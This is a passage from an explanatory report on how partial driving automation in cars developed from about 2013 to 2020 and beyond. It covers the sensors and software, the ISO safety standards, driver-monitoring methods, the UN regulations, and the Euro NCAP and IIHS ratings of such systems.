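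The system could do less than later ones. Clark described it as helping to steer on straight roads and in gentle bends, with the driver's hands still on the wheel. If the driver let go, the system gave warnings and then stopped helping to steer. Drivers had to make any turns on their route themselves. In a later Italian-language text, Mercedes-Benz described the system as driving almost automatically in traffic queues and classed it as partial automation.

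Tesla began installing the equipment about a year before it released the steering software. In October 2014 it announced that every new Model S had a forward radar, a forward camera, 12 ultrasonic sensors and electronically controlled brakes, according to the company statement that Electrek reprinted. In October 2015, an over-the-air update let suitably equipped cars steer within their lane and change lanes when the driver used the turn signal, as Korosec (2015) reported in *Elon Musk*. Owners could now let a car they had already bought steer itself on the motorway.

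The update, version 7.0, combined Autosteer with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Tesla said it would "reduce the driver's workload", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands' with autopilot software*. Within the lane, the driver and the car divided the work much as they did in the Mercedes. The new feature was the lane change, which the driver started and the car carried out.

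New software sometimes started with fewer functions than the earlier version had. Tesla introduced functions in stages on cars with its second generation of hardware, so the same car could do more of the driving after an update. Fortune (2017) reported that an update in March 2017 raised the top speed for Autosteer on those cars from 55 to 80 mph and included lane changes triggered by the turn signal.

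Volvo's Pilot Assist also combined speed control and steering. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* classes it as Level 2. Drivers who had used only the speed control no longer had to make the small steering corrections.

In August 2016 Nissan introduced ProPILOT on the Serena, a family minivan sold in Japan. Nissan designed it for single-lane motorway driving and said it would ease the driver's work in heavy traffic and on long commutes. The system used one camera to follow both the lane and the vehicle ahead, and it could brake the car to a stop. It took over little more of the driving than the Mercedes system had three years earlier, but buyers no longer needed a luxury car to get it. Nissan called it "autonomous drive technology", although the driver had to supervise it.

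In 2017, Cadillac, a General Motors brand, introduced Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as a camera detected that they were watching the road. Under the SAE scale, the driver is responsible for choosing when and where to use a Level 2 system such as this. Super Cruise worked only on specific motorways, which prevented drivers from using it on unsuitable roads by mistake, but they still had to judge the weather and traffic.

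Mercedes-Benz instead used maps to help control speed. Its updated 2017 S-Class was its first car to use map and navigation data in controlling how the car drove, according to Springer Professional. Automotive World reported that the car adjusted its speed automatically for bends and junctions, so speed and steering now both depended on the shape of the road. Until then, a driver approaching a tight bend with adaptive cruise control on might have had to slow the car. The sideways acceleration in a bend is speed² divided by radius. On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, a car travelling at 30 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 3.6 m/s², and it has to slow to about 22 m/s to reduce that to 2 m/s².

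By 2017 partial automation had spread well beyond Mercedes-Benz and Tesla. That year the NTSB addressed its recommendations on Level 2 systems to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan and Volvo as well. Adaptive cruise control had spread further, and was standard on every version of the full-size saloon that Gunter and colleagues tested.

### Changing lanes

A lane change involves deciding to move over, checking that the next lane is empty, and steering across. In most early systems, the driver did the first two. According to IIHS, by March 2020 BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla sold cars that would change lanes when the driver triggered it with the turn signal. The car could steer across using much the same loop as before, with the middle of the neighbouring lane as its target.

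Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot took the car's route into account and proposed lane changes. In areas that Tesla had mapped, it could also change lanes and leave the motorway without a trigger from the driver. The system now made tactical decisions about whether and when to move over, as well as doing operational work such as holding a lane. The driver no longer had to plan the manoeuvre, but had to notice that the car was about to make one and judge whether it was safe.

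IIHS recommended that partially automated cars should not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input. Its researchers accepted that the systems might perform these manoeuvres safely in most situations, but worried that drivers who only had to flick a lever would lose track of the traffic around them and might not check the next lane first. This concern applies whether the driver or the car starts the lane change. General Motors evidently weighed the risk differently, since it planned to add hands-free automatic lane changes to Super Cruise in 2021.

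### Where drivers could switch the systems on

The NTSB distinguished hard constraints, which the car enforces, from soft constraints, which are warnings on the screen or in the manual that a driver can ignore. The table compares the roads and conditions each maker intended its system for with the limits the car enforced.

| System | Where the maker meant it to work | Limits the car applied |
|---|---|---|
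| Mercedes-Benz Steering Assist (2013) | Straight roads and gentle bends | Up to 200 km/h; needed lane lines or, at low speed, a vehicle ahead |
| Tesla Autosteer (as of 2016) | Motorways and other limited-access roads | Needed lane markings, active speed control and a fastened seat belt; slower cruising where the car detected no speed limit |
| Nissan ProPILOT (2016) | A single lane of a motorway | 30 to 100 km/h |
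| Cadillac Super Cruise (2017) | Motorways that its engineers believed it could handle | Satellite positioning restricted it to those motorways |
| Tesla Navigate on Autopilot (as of 2020) | Motorway routes | Only in areas that Tesla had mapped |

Drivers could turn on Tesla's Autosteer on roads it was not meant for. It was intended for limited-access roads, which have slip roads and no junctions where traffic crosses. *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (Axios, 2017) reported that the driver in the Florida crash was using it on a four-lane road that was not limited-access. A lorry turned across his path. Detecting lane markings had been enough for the car's software to make Autosteer available.

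On roads where the car could not detect a speed limit, speed control would hold no more than 45 mph (72 km/h). A driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, but the car returned to 45 mph when the driver let go. On some other roads, drivers could use Autopilot at up to 90 mph, according to the NTSB findings that Fortune reported in September 2017. A speed cap made a crash on an unsuitable road less severe, but it did not keep the driver off that road.

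Lane lines are a poor test of whether a road is suitable for the system, because a motorway and a country road with crossings can have the same ones. The lines give the system something to follow but don't show whether a lorry may cross, a pedestrian may step out or a traffic light may turn red. A map can distinguish these roads, but the carmaker has to survey them and keep the map current, and drivers can't use the system on unmapped roads. In March 2020, Super Cruise was still the only system that used satellite positioning to restrict its use to specific motorways, according to IIHS.

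## How did the car's sensors, computers and software change by 2020?

Early driver aids usually each had their own sensor and a small computer, known as a control unit. A radar unit ran the cruise control, a camera unit found the lane lines, and each applied its own rules. According to Audi's *Assistance systems*, an A8 saloon from before the 2017 redesign had roughly 100 control units and seven data networks.

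Using separate units for each aid let carmakers buy from different suppliers, and a broken lane camera did not stop the radar from working. Separate units were less suitable once a car steered and controlled its speed together. If the radar unit tracked a lorry that the camera unit had missed, two functions could act on conflicting information about the road. Carmakers began to replace these units with a central computer that builds one model of the surroundings for braking, speed control and steering.

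### From one camera chip to a central controller

Carmakers could get several driver aids from one camera and one chip. The Israeli company Mobileye makes a chip called EyeQ, which analyses images from a camera behind the windscreen. The first version, in 2008, could warn of lane departures and collisions and read traffic signs. EyeQ2 followed in 2010 and could also detect pedestrians and support full automatic braking. EyeQ3, in 2014, was powerful enough for partial automation. Each new version was about six times as fast as the one before.

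Audi went further with the A8 it launched in 2017. According to Audi, the car's central controller, the zFAS, was about the size of a tablet computer and contained an EyeQ3 alongside chips from Nvidia, Infineon and Altera. Audi of America's training manual for mechanics, *The 2019 Audi A8 Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), explains that the front camera now sent its images to the zFAS for analysis instead of analysing them itself, and that the zFAS also received data from the radars, the ultrasonic sensors and a new laser scanner.

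The long-range radar reached 250 metres but covered only about 35 degrees, and the laser scanner complemented it by covering 145 degrees out to about 80 metres. The scanner could also distinguish points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 35 centimetres at 80 metres, which is fine enough to measure a car's outline.

Drivers could notice the change when the car helped them steer. In earlier Audis, one function steered in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and another kept the car in its lane from 65 km/h, so the steering help stopped between those speeds as a jam cleared. The new A8 had a single function that worked from a standstill to 250 km/h.

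Audi's A8 was only partly centralised. The radar's control unit still ran the speed control, and it also combined sensor data separately as a backup. The central controller came in four versions, two of which could not support lane centring.

### From image to steering

A car with partial automation turns camera images into steering and braking in several steps. Carmakers publish little about their software, so the last column of this table describes usual practice at the time, and individual systems differed.

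| Step | Result | Learned from data or written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the image | Brightness and colour of each pixel | Written |
| Detection | Vehicles, people, lane lines and free road | Mostly learned |
| Combination with radar | One list of objects with positions and speeds | Written |
| Prediction | Where each object will be over the next few seconds | Mostly written |
| Choice of path and speed | A line to follow and an acceleration | Written |
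| Actuation | Steering torque, brake pressure and motor power | Written |

Suppose the camera image shows a lorry ahead. Detection software draws a box around it, and the bottom of the box shows where the lorry meets the road. On a flat road, the distance follows from geometry:

distance = focal length in pixels × camera height / pixels below the horizon

A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, and radar does the reverse. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 1.3 metres above the road, a lorry whose wheels appear 13 pixels below the horizon is 100 metres away. A vertical error of one pixel changes the estimated distance to 93 or 108 metres, while the same error sideways misplaces the lorry by only 10 centimetres.

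The software checks whether a radar echo and a box in the image are close enough to come from the same object. If they are, it can take the distance and closing speed mainly from the radar and the direction mainly from the camera. It then predicts the lorry's movement, often by assuming that its speed or acceleration will stay the same. The rules for following and steering turn that prediction into commands for the motor, brakes and steering.

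Some of the written rules used numbers that came from data. Tesla planned to build a list of harmless signs and bridges from records of customers' driving, but engineers decided that several cars had to pass an object safely before it went on the list. They also required a collision to be about 99.99% certain before radar could trigger full braking, according to Tesla.

Software trained by machine learning did not keep learning on the road. The object recognition in Audi's A4, A5, Q5 and Q7 had finished training before the cars went into production. A customer's car could supply examples for later training, but its own behaviour changed only when the maker installed new software.

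### How a network recognises a vehicle

The learned part is usually a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the results. For example, a grid with three rows of −1, 0 and 1 gives a total of zero on a plain patch of sky. If the patch's left column has a brightness of 10 and its right column 200, the total is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570, which indicates a vertical edge.

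The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can respond to wheels, number plates or pairs of tail lights. The final layers produce a score for "vehicle" and the position of a box around the vehicle.

Engineers don't choose the weights themselves. They give the network many images in which people have marked the vehicles, and a training program measures how wrong the network's answers are. It then adjusts every weight a little:

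new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error / change in weight)

After many rounds, the network gives high scores to patterns that were common in the marked vehicles. According to Audi, Mobileye's networks learned to classify cars, cyclists and pedestrians this way.

Camera software trained on pictures of the backs of vehicles could miss a lorry crossing the road ahead, because a neural network detects only the patterns it was trained on. The software may rely heavily on tail lights, a number plate and the dark shadow between the rear wheels, and a lorry seen from the side shows few or none of these. The side of its trailer is a long flat panel with a gap underneath, and a pale trailer against a bright sky may have hardly any visible edges.

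If the score falls below a threshold, the software reports no vehicle. The prediction and path software then treats the road as clear, even though nothing in the car has broken down. Lowering the threshold would detect more lorries, but the software would also mistake more shadows and signs for vehicles. Adding side views of lorries to the training images works better, but engineers have to anticipate that view and collect enough examples of it.

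Another approach, used in the A8's software, was to identify areas where the car could drive. The software could then mark the road as blocked even if it did not recognise the type of object in the way. The car's laser scanner also measured shapes without having to recognise them first.

### Tesla's computers

Recognition takes a lot of arithmetic. Passing one three-by-three grid over an image of 1.2 million pixels takes about 11 million multiplications, and a network uses many grids in each of many layers. In a 2019 presentation of Tesla's own chip, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues calculated that multiplying and adding made up 99.7% of the operations in an example network. A chip designed almost entirely for multiplying and adding can therefore run the network much faster than a general-purpose processor.

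Tesla's first Autopilot cars used Mobileye's EyeQ3. In October 2016 Tesla switched to its own recognition software and went from one camera to eight.

| Equipment | Introduced | Sensors | Published computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 1 | 2014 | One camera, a forward radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors | No comparable figure |
| Tesla Hardware 2 | 2016 | Eight cameras, a forward radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors | More than 40 times Hardware 1 |
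| Mobileye EyeQ4 | 2018 | Up to eight sensors | 2.5 trillion operations a second |
| Tesla Hardware 3 | 2019 | As Hardware 2 | 144 trillion operations a second |

The Hardware 3 figure comes from the chip's design. Each network accelerator has 96 × 96 units that can each multiply and add two billion times a second, which makes about 37 trillion operations a second. Each chip has two accelerators, and the computer has two chips. However, WikiChip's *FSD Chip* explains that both chips receive the same data and each works out its own plan for the car. A safety processor compares the two plans before the car acts. If the chips do the same work, only about half of the 144 trillion operations a second contribute to any one plan.

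Nvidia disputed Tesla's comparison of the two companies' computers. Tesla had said that Nvidia's chip performed 21 trillion operations a second, VentureBeat reported. Nvidia's *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* put that chip at 30 trillion, and a computer that paired it with a graphics processor at 160 trillion. Both companies were promoting their products, and the number of operations a second doesn't measure how well a car recognises a lorry.

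Tesla's engineers reported that the company's new computer could process up to 2,300 images a second, 21 times as many as the previous one (Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2020). Divided among eight cameras, this is nearly 290 images per camera each second, compared with about 14 before. At the older rate, a car moving at 30 m/s travels more than two metres between images. The new rate was far higher than ordinary driving requires, so the spare capacity could be used to run larger neural networks.

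### What a detailed map added

Cameras and radar can't see around a bend or through the lorry in front. Cadillac's Super Cruise also used a detailed map and high-precision satellite positioning, according to Fortune (2018). Survey vehicles measured the roads for the map with lidar, as the market-research firm ABI Research explains in *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage*. The positioning has to be precise to restrict the system to approved motorways, because a local road with junctions may run just a few metres away.

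Maps also give the shape of the road beyond the range of the sensors. The 250-metre bend in the earlier example requires a car to slow from 30 to 22 m/s. At a gentle 2 m/s² this takes 104 metres, so the car needs information about the bend at least that far ahead. Audi's A8 could adjust its speed to the route in this way.

A map can't show a broken-down lorry, and it becomes wrong when roadworks move a lane. General Motors also allowed Super Cruise on more types of road. In 2018 the system covered more than 130,000 miles of limited-access motorway. GM TechLink, the company's technical bulletin, announced an expansion to over 200,000 miles by the end of 2019, including divided main roads with some junctions and traffic lights. The car would alert drivers there to take back control for stop signs, lights and crossings, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The expansion was also available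 for Cadillacs from 2018 and 2019, so their drivers could use the system on roads where it hadn't worked when they bought the car.

### Cars that changed after sale

Besides changing the list of approved roads, over-the-air updates could add driving features and improve how the software used a car's sensors. When Tesla released Autosteer on 14 October 2015, as many as 60,000 Model S owners could receive it, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). A year later, another update gave the software access to six times as many objects from the car's existing radar, with more information about each.

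Tesla's gradual release of functions on its second generation of hardware (Hardware 2) also delayed safety features. In October 2016 the company announced that cars with Hardware 2 would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking (AEB), collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control while it tested the new software. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted the announcement. A Model S built that September could brake automatically in an emergency, but one built in November could not until it received an update. Tesla also used updates to restrict existing features. In January 2016 it added a limit on the speed at which Autosteer would work on residential roads.

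These changes cause problems for crash researchers, who often identify a car's equipment from its model year or identification number, because neither shows which software was running on the day of a crash. Suppose AEB prevents 40% of rear-end crashes, but it is switched off for the first quarter of the distance a group of cars covers. A study that counts those cars as equipped from the day of sale will find a reduction of only 30%.

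Researchers could compare the same cars before and after a software update, which avoids differences between owners. But traffic and weather change over the same period, and most of the cars may receive the update within weeks, leaving no similar group without it for comparison. A car's computer may also have been replaced, since Tesla designed Hardware 3 so that a technician could fit it in place of the previous version. For a reliable study, researchers need the maker's records of what each car had installed and when.

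### Faults, and systems that misread the road without one

Carmakers already had a method for dealing with broken electronics. ISO published its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, in November 2011. Engineers list the ways in which a system could malfunction, judge the danger of each and design protection to match. They rate severity from 0 to 3, exposure to the situation from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that people are least able to prevent the harm. If none of the ratings is zero, the required safety level follows a simple pattern:

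severity + exposure + controllability = 7 for level A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D

Level D demands the most rigorous work, and totals below 7 need only normal quality control.

A fault could make the steering motor turn the wheel hard on a motorway. The result could be fatal (3), people drive on motorways often (4), and few drivers could keep control of the car (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If a separate limit keeps the motor weak enough for almost any driver to resist, the controllability score falls to 1 and the level to B. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that the rating depends on the abilities of average drivers, whom the engineers have to define. Partial automation makes this harder, because a driver who is looking away will react later.

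Duplication is a common protection against faults. Tesla's Hardware 3 has two chips, each with its own power supply and memory, so the computer can keep working if one part fails. But if both chips run the same network on the same images, they will probably make the same mistakes. If both miss a lorry seen side-on, comparing their plans will not reveal the error.

ISO 26262 did not cover such a mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) excludes how well a system performs when it is working normally, and gives adaptive cruise control as one example. A radar that filters out stopped vehicles, as its designers intended, is therefore not faulty under the standard. *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reported that systems with compliant hardware and bug-free software could still fail on the road.

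ISO therefore developed ISO 21448. The first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was mainly for emergency braking and systems at Levels 1 and 2. Engineers using it look for weaknesses in the design and the circumstances that trigger them. In one of ISO's examples, AEB mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The weakness is poor recognition, and the trigger is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

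The later edition, ISO (2022), also treats an inattentive Level 2 driver as foreseeable misuse. It describes a crash that happens only if the car steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera misses the inattention. If the car steers wrongly once in 10,000 km, drivers are inattentive 10% of the time and the camera misses 5% of those cases, all three coincide once in two million kilometres. This figure assumes the three events are independent, but low sun could dazzle the road camera and the cabin camera at the same time.

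Showing that dangerous false braking is rare takes a lot of driving. If it occurs once in N kilometres on average, the chance of driving n kilometres without a case is e^(−n/N), which falls to 5% when n is about 3N. A maker therefore needs about three million kilometres without a case to show with 95% confidence that false braking of this kind happens less than once in a million kilometres. After a large software update, the maker may have to collect much of that evidence again.

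ISO's June 2022 edition covers every level of automation and adds a section on monitoring systems after customers start using them. By then, the cars built from 2013 to 2020 were already on the road, and some were still receiving new software.

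## How did the car check that the driver was supervising?

Cars checked for signs that usually accompany supervision, such as a hand on the steering wheel or a face turned towards the road, because no sensor in a car can measure supervision itself. Carmakers programmed the car to respond when the sign was missing. According to IIHS, most systems on sale in March 2020 checked only for the driver's hands.

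### Steering force, touch and cameras

The cheapest check used the torque sensor already built into electric power steering, which measures how hard the driver turns the wheel so that the motor can add help accordingly. The sensor can also indicate whether anyone is holding the wheel. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre, so a pull of 3 newtons on the rim of a wheel with a radius of 0.18 metres produces 0.54 newton metres.

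Checking for torque on the steering wheel often fails to detect drivers who are holding it properly. If a driver rests one hand on each side of the wheel and presses down with 3 newtons on both, the opposing torques cancel out, and the car tells an attentive driver to hold the wheel. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then small twists from a rough road may register as hands on the wheel.

A touch sensor in the steering wheel's rim detects even a light grip that puts no turning force on the wheel. The sensor is a conductive layer under the rim's covering, and a nearby hand changes the amount of electric charge the layer holds at a given voltage. Thick gloves can weaken the signal, and the sensor doesn't measure whether the person holding the wheel is ready to steer.

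Neither sensor monitors the driver's eyes. When lane centring is on, the wheel turns correctly even if the driver's hands are only resting on it and the driver is looking away from the road. An inattentive driver could therefore pass some of these checks, and investigators later examined crashes in which that had happened.

A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of supervision. Infrared lamps usually light the face so that the camera works at night. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth in the image and uses their relative positions to estimate which way the head is facing. Estimating gaze is harder, because the software must also locate the pupils, which are only a few pixels wide. Dark glasses or low sun can hide them. A camera that measures only head direction may miss a driver who moves only the eyes to glance down at a phone.

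Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show what the driver was thinking about. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a vehicle rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), says that monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about something else.

IIHS considered neither hands nor head direction foolproof and recommended combining several measurements. It suggested using a camera and also recording the driver's own small steering corrections and how quickly the driver responded to reminders. Measuring response time is useful because it briefly tests the driver on something close to the real job of noticing an event and acting on it. Super Cruise fell short of this advice because it relied on its camera alone.

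### From a reminder to a stopped car

When the check fails, the car has to regain the driver's attention, and if that doesn't work, deal with a driver who may be asleep or ill. IIHS set out a full sequence in its 2020 recommendations:

1. The car shows a brief visual reminder.
2. If the driver doesn't respond quickly, it shows a more urgent message and adds a sound or a physical alert, such as a vibrating seat.
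3. Moments later, it uses visual, audible and physical alerts together.
4. It keeps all three going, drops further back from the vehicle ahead and pulses the brakes.
5. It switches on the hazard lights and slows gradually to a stop, preferably after moving to the hard shoulder.

The driver can interrupt the stop at any time by taking over the steering and pedals. After such a stop, or after too many reminders, the car should keep partial automation off for the rest of the drive. Otherwise, a driver could respond briefly to each reminder and go back to ignoring the road.

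No carmaker had all of these measures in 2020. Some systems alerted the driver only with a light and a sound. Others switched themselves off when the driver ignored repeated alerts, which is dangerous if the driver is unconscious, because then nobody is steering.

IIHS later timed the alerts of 14 systems for *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). To meet its limits, a system had to give a visual alert plus a sound or vibration within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third kind of alert or start an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car had to begin slowing within 35 seconds, send a call for help and lock the driver out of the system. The table includes later versions of three systems that were on sale by 2017, along with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and the best-rated system, Lexus Teammate.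 Its distances assume a steady 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| System | Two kinds of alert | Third alert or slowdown | Emergency measures, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 4 s (120 m) | 16 s (480 m) | 2 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist, hands-on version | About 6 s (180 m) | About 21 s (630 m) | 1 |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Within 10 s (300 m) | Within 20 s (600 m) | 3 |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 software | More than 15 s (450 m) | No figure | 2 |
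| Volvo Pilot Assist | More than 15 s (450 m) | No figure | 1 |

IIHS tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) and Autopilot on the same model with the same software version. Full Self-Driving (Beta) came close to meeting the limits for reminders, so Autopilot's slower reminders were probably a software choice rather than a limitation of the equipment.

Carmakers revised their systems while keeping the names, so a 2017 Volvo or a 2016 Nissan may not have had these timings. The timings show how much the designs still differed years later, when carmakers had had plenty of time to learn from one another.

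A car travelling at 30 m/s could cover eight times the distance it needs to stop with hard braking before Autopilot's sound and visual alerts had both begun. Even with the quick Lexus alert, the car would travel 120 metres first. The alerts could shorten a long lapse in attention, but none would help a driver who looked away for two or three seconds at the wrong moment.

### Europe's rule about hands

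UN Regulation 79, on steering, applies in the European Union and in many other countries that have agreed to recognise each other's approvals. From April 2018, a new type of car with lane centring could get approval only if the system detected whether the driver was holding the wheel. Models with older approvals could stay on sale for some time.

The regulation allows the driver's hands to be off the wheel for 15 seconds before the car must display a picture of hands on a steering wheel. At 30 seconds the picture must turn red and a sound must begin. If the driver still doesn't take hold, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound an emergency signal, different from the earlier sound, for at least five seconds or until the driver holds the wheel again.

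At 30 m/s, a car can therefore travel 450 metres before the first warning, 900 metres before the first sound and 1.8 kilometres before lane centring ends. At 130 km/h, a common European motorway limit, it can travel nearly 2.2 kilometres before lane centring ends. The final step is also the weakest, because once the car stops steering, it can drift over the lane line within seconds, before the emergency signal has finished.

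UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) added stricter conditions for lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the car must give a warning within three seconds of the start of the procedure. It must cancel the lane change if the driver still isn't holding the wheel when the manoeuvre is due to begin. The function may work only on roads that have a physical barrier between directions and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The car must confirm that it is on such a road in at least two independent ways.

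Regulation 79 did not require cars to monitor the driver's eyes, and a system designed for hands-free driving, such as Super Cruise, could not meet the regulation's rule for lane centring.

### Adding the eyes

Regulation 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed together and go beyond what Regulation 79 allows. It requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The eye check must use at least the driver's gaze, or head position when the camera can't determine gaze or when head position shows inattention sooner. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The system may not start unless it can monitor the driver.

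The table gives the latest times the two regulations allow, again with distances at 30 m/s. The entries for hands under Regulation 171 are ranges because the car may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

| Stage | Hands off, Regulation 79 | Hands off, Regulation 171 | Eyes off, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s (450 m) | 5–10 s (150–300 m) | 5 s (150 m) |
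| Stronger warning | 30 s (900 m) | 15–20 s (450–600 m) | 8 s (240 m) |
| Last step | System off at 60 s (1,800 m) | Emergency response at 25–30 s (750–900 m) | Emergency response at 18 s (540 m) |

If the driver keeps looking away, the car must also tell them within 13 seconds to take over the steering, or both the steering and the speed control. The emergency response brings the car to a stop. If a driver triggers more than one emergency response, the maker must have a way to block the system until the car is next started.

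If a timer reset whenever the driver glanced up, someone could keep looking away for a few seconds at a time without triggering a warning. UNECE requires carmakers to address this behavior, for example by requiring a longer look at the road before the warning ends, but lets them decide the details.

The regulation didn't apply to cars already on the road. It also doesn't cover systems approved under Regulation 79, unless the maker declares them part of a newer system. A car built in 2019 can therefore still allow the driver 15 seconds with their hands off the wheel.

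### Europe moves towards hands-free driving

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a further revision that allows hands-free driving on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, describes the change and objects to it in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). It argues that a driver who is looking ahead may still not be following the traffic, and that people are poorly suited to watching a machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations, Norway's delegate welcomed the improved monitoring but thought that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

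The responsible UN committee adopted the revision in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). A separate proposal from April would let cars under an earlier version of the rules omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

According to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 after 18 months of tests, the first such approval in Europe. RDW considered that the system improved road safety when drivers used it properly, and warned that the European and American versions were not comparable. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, a summary of an Electrek article, reported that RDW later approved an update that warned drivers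 earlier and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, and that ten more countries recognised the Dutch approval. The update was for cars with a newer computer than Tesla had fitted to any car by 2020.

EU-wide approval needed a vote by the member states. As of 1 December 2026, that vote was possibly two weeks away, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Why the United States had no equivalent

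In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and regulators don't approve a type of car before it goes on sale. Carmakers may also sell a feature that no standard covers. No standard limited hands-off time or required lane-centring systems to check that the driver was engaged, so Cadillac could launch a hands-free system in 2017 without government approval.

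NHTSA had the power to write a driver-monitoring standard, but the law requires its standards to be objective, so that a carmaker can run a defined test and learn whether the car passes. Such a test is much easier to write for stopping distance than for a driver's attention. That difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the lack of a standard, since the UN's regulators set time limits for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road. The NTSB called for driver-monitoring standards in February 2020, but it investigates accidents and can't make rules.

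NHTSA can also seek a recall when a car already on sale has a safety defect. It did so with Autopilot, which Tesla recalled in 2023 to change the controls meant to keep drivers engaged.

ETSC points out that carmakers in the United States have to report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, while the European Union has no central agency that monitors them. European campaigners would like to copy the American arrangement. Although European authorities know more about a system before it goes on sale, NHTSA is better placed to find out what happens afterwards.

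Tesla switched to monitoring drivers through the cabin camera in 2024, and American drivers using Full Self-Driving have since been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News. In September 2026, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring worked, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

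### Euro NCAP's grades of 2020

Independent testers gave buyers information that government approval did not. In October 2020, Euro NCAP graded ten cars on their motorway assistance (Euro NCAP, 2020). It scored how well each system drove, how well it kept the driver involved, and how well the car coped with emergencies, including an incapacitated driver. It based the grade on the lower of the first two scores, added to the third, so a carmaker could not make up for poor driver engagement by improving the steering.

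| Car | Vehicle assistance | Driver engagement | Safety backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 86 | 85 | 89 | Very good |
| BMW 3 Series | 82 | 83 | 90 | Very good |
| Audi Q8 | 83 | 78 | 84 | Very good |
| Ford Kuga | 66 | 73 | 86 | Good |
| Volkswagen Passat | 76 | 79 | 61 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model 3 | 91 | 36 | 95 | Moderate |
| Nissan Juke | 52 | 70 | 72 | Moderate |
| Volvo V60 | 71 | 78 | 49 | Moderate |
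| Renault Clio | 62 | 69 | 43 | Entry |
| Peugeot 2008 | 61 | 74 | 40 | Entry |

The Tesla scored highest for assistance and backup but by far the lowest for engagement. Its total was 131, from 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. If its engagement score had matched its assistance score, its total would have been 186, the highest of any car.

Weak monitoring accounts for only part of Tesla's result. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving 2020* (2020) divides the engagement score into four parts worth 25 points each. Tesla got 10 for driver monitoring, 10 for consumer information, 16.5 for showing the system's status, and nothing for collaboration, because Autopilot stopped assisting when the driver steered around an obstacle. Full marks for monitoring would have raised its total to about 146 and its grade to Good, still below the three leading cars. ETSC's *Euro NCAP launches ratings for advanced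 driver assistance systems* reports that the testers also criticized Tesla for misleading marketing and for not having a camera to monitor the driver.

### The American ratings of 2024

Automotive Fleet reported that IIHS had expected to publish ratings in 2022, but the first came out in March 2024. IIHS rated none of the 14 systems good. Lexus Teammate was acceptable, Super Cruise in the GMC Sierra and the hands-on ProPILOT Assist in the Nissan Ariya were marginal, and the other 11 were poor.

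To test driver monitoring, engineers recorded whether each system detected that its camera had no clear view of the driver, that the driver was looking down, or that the driver's hands were off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, occupied. No system detected everything it should have. Ford's two systems came closest, while Mercedes-Benz had no driver-facing camera. Monitoring was the only category in which IIHS gave no system a good rating. IIHS's president, David Harkey, was reassured that at least one system performed well in each category, which meant the remedies already existed, but this was a little generous about monitoring.

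A system could be rated poor overall and still check the driver reasonably well. Ford's systems had good attention reminders and acceptable monitoring, but they lost points on safety features, a category that covers whether partial automation works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking turned off. A more advanced system also didn't necessarily have better safeguards. The Ariya's hands-free ProPILOT was rated poor, below the hands-on version available on the same car.

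BMW and Mercedes-Benz earned Euro NCAP's highest grade in 2020 but poor ratings from IIHS in 2024. The two organisations tested different models and used different criteria. Euro NCAP rewarded capable assistance and clear information as well as monitoring, whereas IIHS concentrated on preventing misuse and lapses of attention. The IIHS ratings are therefore a better guide to whether a car would notice a distracted driver.

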